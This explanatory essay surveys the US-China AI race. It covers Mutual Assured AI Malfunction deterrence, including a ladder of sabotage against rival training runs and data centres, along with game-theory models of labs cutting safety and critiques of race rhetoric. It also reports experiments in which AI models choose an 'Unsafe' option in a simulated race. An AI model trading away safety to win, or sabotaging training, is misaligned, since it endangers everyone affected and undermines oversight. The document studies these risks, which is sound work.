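Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their strategy, the United States would strengthen its economy and armed forces and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. It would also rely on a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

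They argue that if China built a superintelligence and lost control of it, Americans might die along with everyone else. If China kept control, it might gain enough military power to dictate terms to the United States. Either way, the United States would have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded, and China would have the same reason to stop an American one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of ways to do so:

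1. Spies collect information about the rival's project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training process, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Defending against all of this would be very difficult. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders could still sabotage the buried data centre. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little to gain from starting, so both sides hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists by default and governments only need to recognise it.

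Keeping it peaceful would also require both sides to remain vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972, so neither should try to fortify its data centres. Each would need to know which projects the other would attack and how, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would have to keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes and terrorists. Large data centres should be far from cities in case they are attacked.

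The two sides would also have to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a developer's code and report only whether it complies, and they also mention joint off-switches. They dismiss a moratorium without verification as toothless, but their own proposal needs several of the things a treaty would need. The main difference is that a state could carry out the sabotage without a treaty or anyone else's approval.

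### Whether deterrence would work

Satellites can spot a large data centre but cannot show what a company is training inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could learn enough about most companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. That might reveal what researchers plan and believe, but it would help less in judging how capable an unfinished model will become, which the researchers often do not know themselves.

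Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's success at 100, and the harm from sabotaging the rival's project, including any retaliation, at 20. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if the government thinks the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. That estimate could easily be too high, leading the government to attack a harmless project, or too low, leading it to wait too long.

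There might also be little time to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project in which AI systems do all the research and progress becomes ten times faster, so six months of progress would take about 18 days. A spy agency could discover such a project too late to stop it covertly.

Secret sabotage can also be misread. Training runs often fail unpredictably, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides sabotage. But if a developer mistakes sabotage for a software fault, its government receives no warning, and if the developer makes the opposite mistake, its government may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

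Critics worry most about war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides rather than speed them up, but warns that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missile attacks would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. In the example above, the government's loss from acting might rise from 20 to 80 if it had to use missiles. It would then gain by acting only when it thought the rival had more than an 80 per cent chance of success, and the rival might doubt that it would ever act.

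Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw some of this. They want governments to develop more ways of disabling AI projects through cyberattacks, so that they would not need missiles, and to agree not to fortify data centres. But they also want good security against hackers, to protect models from thieves and terrorists. A country that followed this advice could make its projects harder to sabotage quietly, and so weaken the deterrent.

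The two instruments also conflict. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A commission that advises Congress on China has proposed an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the project because they expect China to attack it or escalate in some other way. By the same reasoning, export controls that worked very well could give China a motive for sabotage. The United States might avoid this by keeping only a modest lead, but it does not know how large a lead China would tolerate.

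## The view that there is no single race and that talk of one does harm

Some researchers think American companies are racing one another towards AGI, while China mostly wants to spread AI through its economy. If so, the two countries are not competing for the same prize, and export controls and threats of sabotage make less sense. These researchers argue that politicians who describe this as a single race make a real one more likely. They want ordinary regulation of AI companies and cooperation with China on safety instead of a national effort to win.

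### The case against the word

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. They thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that there was real competition, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But the language still matters. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), if people see research as a fierce contest, ethical concerns start to look like obstacles.

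By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world largely "a fiction". A race needs more than one competitor, and he saw little sign that China was trying to win. In his view, the actual race to AGI was mainly between American companies.

He also pointed out that many of the people telling the story profit from it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on research he co-wrote, gives examples. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website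 warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the AI Action Plan, and gave it as a reason to relax copyright law.

A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this makes the story false. But the story seems to resolve very few policy questions, since Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales and Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them.

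### What political scientists mean by an arms race

Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. In 1979 Michael Wallace defined it as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. In an arms race, military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year after inflation, and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent, compared with 4 to 5 per cent normally.

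Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on rivalry and capabilities, but not the one on spending. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition".

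The Pentagon's budget request for AI is small but has grown quickly. According to Transformer, which evidently uses a narrower count, it rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year before inflation. That is well above Wallace's threshold, which is meant for total military spending. Applying it to AI alone would be misleading, because spending on almost any new technology grows fast at first.

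A bigger problem is that the test leaves out most of the money spent on AI. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about as much as the American defence budget in 2020. Scharre replies that most private investment in AI does not go into weapons. That is true, but if AGI brought military dominance, a state could gain that dominance from a company's data centre without unusual growth in its defence budget. The test shows that AI is not a traditional arms race, but it cannot rule out another kind of dangerous race.

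Scharre does not think that competition between states over AI is an arms race. He describes the situation as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure.

### How belief in a race can start one

Germany developed chemical weapons for the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Scharre writes that soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and that neither side gained much military advantage.

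Mistaken beliefs could have a similar effect on AI if the competition is an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with payoffs of 5 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Suppose each government puts the chance at 50 per cent, so both hold back. If American officials then become convinced that the chance is only 20 per cent, they will race, even though nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials will see this and race as well, which will seem to confirm the Americans' belief.

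The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call belief in an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. There is some anecdotal evidence of this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

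In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each state races whatever it believes about the other, so changing the rhetoric would not help. The critics' warning about relations between states therefore depends on the AI race being an assurance game. Their complaint about domestic politics doesn't depend on this, because talk of a race can weaken American safety law whatever China does. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

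### What the two countries are pursuing

China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries, boost the economy and help with the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic than the English one. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

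Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. China also has practical reasons to concentrate on applications. It has fewer advanced chips and less capital than the United States, but it has a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data.

American companies, by contrast, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of building AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Their government is less focused on AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. This is also a contest over adoption, so American companies differ more from the Chinese government than the American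 government does.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but disputes that it has given AGI a low priority. Chinese researchers may also take a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that making language models larger will be enough and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that American companies may struggle to change course if he is right.

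Beijing also appears to see AI as a matter of national power. In April 2025 Xi called it "a strategic technology" and told officials to master advanced chips, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. This cautious conclusion seems about right. A secret project would not appear in a Five-Year Plan, although it would probably need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly if American systems kept improving.

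### The gap, the open models and the money

If the two states were racing to superintelligence, their behaviour should differ from ordinary commercial competition in several ways:

| | If the states were racing | If they were not |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap between the best models** | The government that is behind treats the gap as an emergency and pays to close it | The country that is behind accepts a delay if its models are cheap and good enough |
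| **Open-weight models, which anyone may download** | Each side keeps its best models secret | Companies give models away to attract users |
| **Investment** | Both governments pool money and chips in a few large projects | Private investors pay for most of it, and totals may differ widely |

In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The delay has sometimes been short. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a rival four months later. Arbel and Tokson explain that competitors learned from o1 which approach worked, even though OpenAI revealed little about its methods. Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of American models. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than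 16 million exchanges with its models.

A gap of a few months is therefore weak evidence of whether China is racing, because a country could stay that close by racing or by copying. If China keeps up in large part by copying, a slowdown in the United States would slow China somewhat too. That would weaken the argument that American restraint gives China the lead.

The open-weight models look more like commercial competition than a struggle for world dominance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The Lowy Institute notes that Chinese models have found customers abroad, including American technology companies. A report by two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users, according to The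 Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). A government that expected AI to decide a struggle for dominance would probably not let its companies give such models to its rival. Still, releasing models openly can help a country compete for influence, since developers who build on Chinese models help make them the standard.

Spending on AI is much higher in the United States than in China. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The largest Chinese sum mentioned in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* is the 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) announced by the Bank of China, about a fifth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Chinese companies might spend much more if they could buy the best chips, so low spending does not prove low ambition. CEPA's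 *AI and Arms Races* warns that AI statistics are so numerous that careful selection can support almost any story about who is ahead.

### Whether anyone could win

The AI Action Plan compares the competition with the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish line. Each advance gives the leader an advantage only until others copy the advance. The leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. For similar reasons, the host of CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* doubts that anyone won the electricity race.

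Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. They think AI is different because it depends less on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up, which would give the race a finish line. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement, but Rendall and colleagues think the work AI agents do for AI developers may already be an early form of it. Arbel and Tokson would still oppose racing to superintelligence because nobody knows how to keep it under control, but that objection doesn't show that there is no race.

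### Countries that need access more than a winner

"Winning" can mean military or economic supremacy, and AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* considers what each would mean for other countries. A superpower preparing for war would limit other countries' access to its best AI, for fear that they might leak it or resell the chips. One that wanted economic supremacy would have more reason to treat them as customers. The United States has taken both approaches with Brazil, offering to sell it AI infrastructure but requiring licences for the chips.

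For a country with no frontier AI company, whether America or China is six months ahead may matter less than whether its hospitals, universities and businesses can afford computing power and whether a foreign government can cut it off. *The Great AI Game*, a study by the Austrian institute oiip, describes how the states and companies that control AI infrastructure try to deny competitors access to it. Open-weight models offer some protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a country has already downloaded. But running a large model still takes chips, which is why proposals at the Bridgetown summit included regional pools of them.

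China has taken up this cause at the UN, where its ambassador called the freedom to choose AI products "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Chinese companies would benefit, but poorer countries have their own reasons to want a choice of suppliers.

Access would not protect them from a disaster caused by frontier AI, though. If an American or Chinese company lost control of a powerful system, countries that had only wanted cheaper computing could suffer as much as the competitors. So they have an interest in how the leading companies behave, even if they don't care which company is ahead.

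### The reply that they say they are racing

The strongest reply to the critics is that powerful people say they are racing and act accordingly. President Trump said in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems, and said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI would not do what people wanted. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, dropped a safety commitment in 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Futures Garden's *The AI Race*.

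A post by the research group AI Impacts compares the rush to build AI to champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. However hard they play, the event is not a chess tournament, because winning at chess gets them nothing. Similarly, companies and governments may be rushing to build AI even though going fast is bad for them and for everyone else.

This is a good answer to the claim that racing must be rational because everyone is doing it. It is less reassuring about safety, since a race that people run by mistake can cause the same accidents as one they run for good reasons. Persuading them that they are mistaken could help, but only if each of them also expects the others to slow down.

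The American government's behaviour is also inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which is odd if it thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. The companies have been more consistent. Congress could pass a law to slow them all down without waiting for a treaty.

If the critics are wrong about China, such a law could cost the United States some of its lead. The clearest warning signs would be a Chinese decision to pool companies' chips in a national project or to stop those companies from publishing their best models. The data on computing capacity that GPAI plans to collect might have helped reveal the pooling of chips, but China is not a member.

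## Whether rivals would cut safety to win

Companies and governments could race hard without neglecting safety, for example if precautions took little time. The views described so far differ on how strongly competition would push them to neglect it. Researchers have mostly studied this question with mathematical models, because nobody can rerun the AI race under different conditions. More recently, they have also run experiments in which people or AI systems play simplified races for points.

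### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones start from. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

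A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. Armstrong and colleagues state the result with little algebra, but the derivation is short:

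1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D.
2. Winning is therefore worth at most about s − D to the follower.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e.
4. The follower lets the leader win if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

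With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, if it lets the leader win and at most 0.2 if it overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.4 and get almost 0.4 rather than 0.3. So the leader cuts safety even though it is going to win, because otherwise the follower would cut further and overtake it.

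### Sharing benefits, widening leads and publishing progress

Sharing the benefits of AI lowers enmity, since a team minds less about losing if it will still get a share. In the example, reducing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.2 removes the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Either arrangement helps only if the follower believes that the leader will still share after winning.

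A bigger lead also raises safety. With e at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. This supports the view that staying ahead is safer than global rules. But how a country gets its lead matters. If the United States doubled its lead with export controls, and China then minded an American victory twice as much, D/e would stay the same and nobody would be safer.

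Publishing how far each side has got can help or harm. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than skipping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
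| Only their own | 33% | 72% |
| Both | 42% | 35% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, while a team that also knows its rival's takes them when the race is close. In this example, publishing capabilities somewhat increases the danger between bitter rivals and halves it between friendlier ones. The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, but this is hardly possible in practice because governments and companies know about their own projects.

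### Why the models disagree about openness

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, a team that leads by k after allowing for precautions wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)). Here m is how decisive a small lead is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If k is 0.2, the leading team has a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when m is 20.

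They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise the chance of winning. Publishing both sides' capabilities is riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races. In their main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, publishing becomes riskier once decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states have more reason to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence can be built at all. Openness would therefore be safest early on, while nobody knows which research will work, and most dangerous near the end.

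Secrecy has its own risks. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, it had already built 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

More recent work is more favorable to openness. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the one that stops may fall far behind before its rival reacts, so both may keep going until disaster strikes. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, they always keep going until disaster. Learning sooner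 can even make things worse when trust is moderate, since each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume. If a firm can hide a new system for a while before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The models differ mainly in what rivals can do with the information. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to choose a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. A report that China has nearly caught up might therefore speed up the race, while a reliable report that it has stopped a training run might slow it down. GPAI's planned data on computing capacity would be more like the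 first report unless the rivals had already agreed to hold back.

### When safety research or regulation backfires

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Suppose a cautious version carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster and a more powerful version 20 per cent, so both states choose the cautious one. If researchers halve the risk of the powerful version, the states may decide it is worth using, and the risk they run rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

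Further research eventually reduces the danger again, and Stafford and colleagues find that this happens sooner between bitter rivals, who would have used the dangerous version anyway. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that every safety breakthrough makes the world safer, but it gives the United States and China little reason to do less safety research.

They disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. If enmity is high, a fairly capable laggard may gamble on an unsafe version because it cannot win otherwise, so the danger falls if the laggard catches up. They compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. Holding China slightly behind could then be more dangerous than letting it draw level or leaving it so far behind that gambling would be pointless.

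The case for regulation depends largely on who unsafe development would hurt. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and co-authors, describes a race in which teams must complete a certain number of steps to win. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe teams move faster but risk a setback that hurts only themselves.

A simplified version shows when a rule would help. Suppose two evenly matched teams run one race after another and split the prize if they tie. A team that skips precautions is 1.5 times as fast as one that takes them, but loses its winnings with probability p. The only downside of precautions is the time they take.

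- If p is below one third, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, because 1.5(1 − p) is greater than 1. A rule that required precautions would only slow them down.
- If p is between one third and two thirds, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a team that cuts safety alone wins the whole prize instead of half. A rule would help both.
- If p is above two thirds, a team has nothing to gain by cutting safety against a safe rival. A rule would mainly reassure each team about the other.

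The argument against a rule in the first case fails if a setback also hurts outsiders. With frontier AI it probably would, so the argument for regulation is stronger than this example suggests. Han and co-authors also distinguish near prizes from distant ones, for which the running cost of precautions matters more.

### How much danger would make rivals hold back

Roussel and colleagues argue that states would pause if a catastrophe were bad enough, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals may race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

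The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a rival is certain to release a system with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If my system is just as dangerous and I release it first, the world faces the same 20 per cent risk, but I get the benefits of winning. The size of the disaster makes no difference to my choice. If my restraint would lead the rival to hold back too, or at least reduce the danger, a larger disaster gives me a stronger reason to stop.

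Fudenberg and Koh's model of pausing gives a rough idea of how much danger profit-seeking firms would accept. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both race, but safety research can keep up with only half that pace of development. Slowing to the safe pace lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year. Both firms would prefer to slow down only if racing carried at least about a 10 per cent risk of disaster a year. Most people would find a far smaller risk unacceptable, but in this model the firms count only their own lost profits. Even when both would prefer to slow down, they may be in an assurance game and race because neither trusts the other to slow down too.

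At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### More companies, more speed

Most models of states have two players, but several American companies are competing at the frontier. In Armstrong's model, if nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that adding firms makes each put more of its resources into speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition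 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well try to win.

One argument is that a single firm can help by convincingly committing to move slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. Gan models three companies during the period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on the compute they put into making AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly.

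In this model, requiring more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than limiting speed does. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to do little to slow development.

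These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario, not from measurement. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into research, and set the strength of competition to produce that result. When the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces it. The model can estimate what would be lost in such a race, but it is not evidence that companies are in one.

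Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

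The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, and its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they did not. A separate test of people's appetite for risk also failed to predict who would choose Unsafe.

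The scoring may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect far more in both groups: about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27 points in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group.

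Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the two were level and the participant had last played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This fits the idea that people act recklessly when they fear a rival will.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices after a Safe move, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After an Unsafe move, being behind was associated with slightly fewer Unsafe choices. The researchers did not predict any of these patterns in advance, so another experiment should test them.

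In the experiment, a reckless winner lost its own points but did not harm its opponent, so the results are weak evidence of how people would treat a danger to everyone. Online volunteers playing for points may also behave differently from executives with shareholders, regulators and safety teams.

### AI systems playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven AI models with those of 340 people playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time.

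Another 180 races had three to five players and used two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of rounds when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When its instructions gave it a risk-loving character, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Adding players had no consistent effect.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model in detail and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. In a separate test, relabelling the choices as P and Q changed how a model played, although the rules stayed the same. The results are a useful warning to anyone who plans to let AI agents negotiate or compete on their behalf, but they are poor evidence of what companies or governments would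 do.

The same caution applies to the simulation in *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), in which Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. A model may have a lot of information about its developer, but it is not accountable to that developer's investors.

War games with human players are richer but harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, players represent governments and companies such as Google and Baidu. In one five-player game, the person playing China spent heavily on secret moves from the start and gained an advantage in cyber operations, while the American side tried to negotiate a halt to advanced AI. That seems plausible, but another group might have played quite differently. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes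 RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis. These exercises are better suited to finding gaps in American plans than to measuring how often competitors would cut safety.

### What the models leave out

Models of races between states usually treat each country as a single player. Suppose the United States leads China by 0.4, but the best American company leads the next by only 0.05. If enmity is 0.5 in both races, Armstrong's formula gives a safety level of 0.8 for the race between states and 0.1 for the race between companies. The national lead provides little safety unless the government makes the companies use it to take more precautions.

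Most of the models also assume that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. Many failures, such as a faulty product that drives away customers, would mainly hurt the developer. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the follower gets 0.5 whether the leader succeeds or fails, it has less reason to overtake, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7. If the harm fell mostly on people outside the race, neither competitor would have much reason to prevent it.

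Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay releasing AI to learn from a rival's experience, so being first may not always be best. Some safety work also makes a product better, which gives a company a reason to do it even in a race. For example, teaching an AI to follow instructions reliably may win customers as well as reduce danger. A company has much less reason to spend months checking for a rare failure that customers would never notice, so it is most likely to cut that kind of work under competition.

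## Whether voluntary commitments change behaviour

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have promised governments, usually at international summits or the White House, that they will do safety work despite competitive pressure. The promises carry no penalties. They have led companies to publish safety policies and let outsiders test some of their models, but there is little sign that any promise has slowed a company down.

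### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but set no limits.

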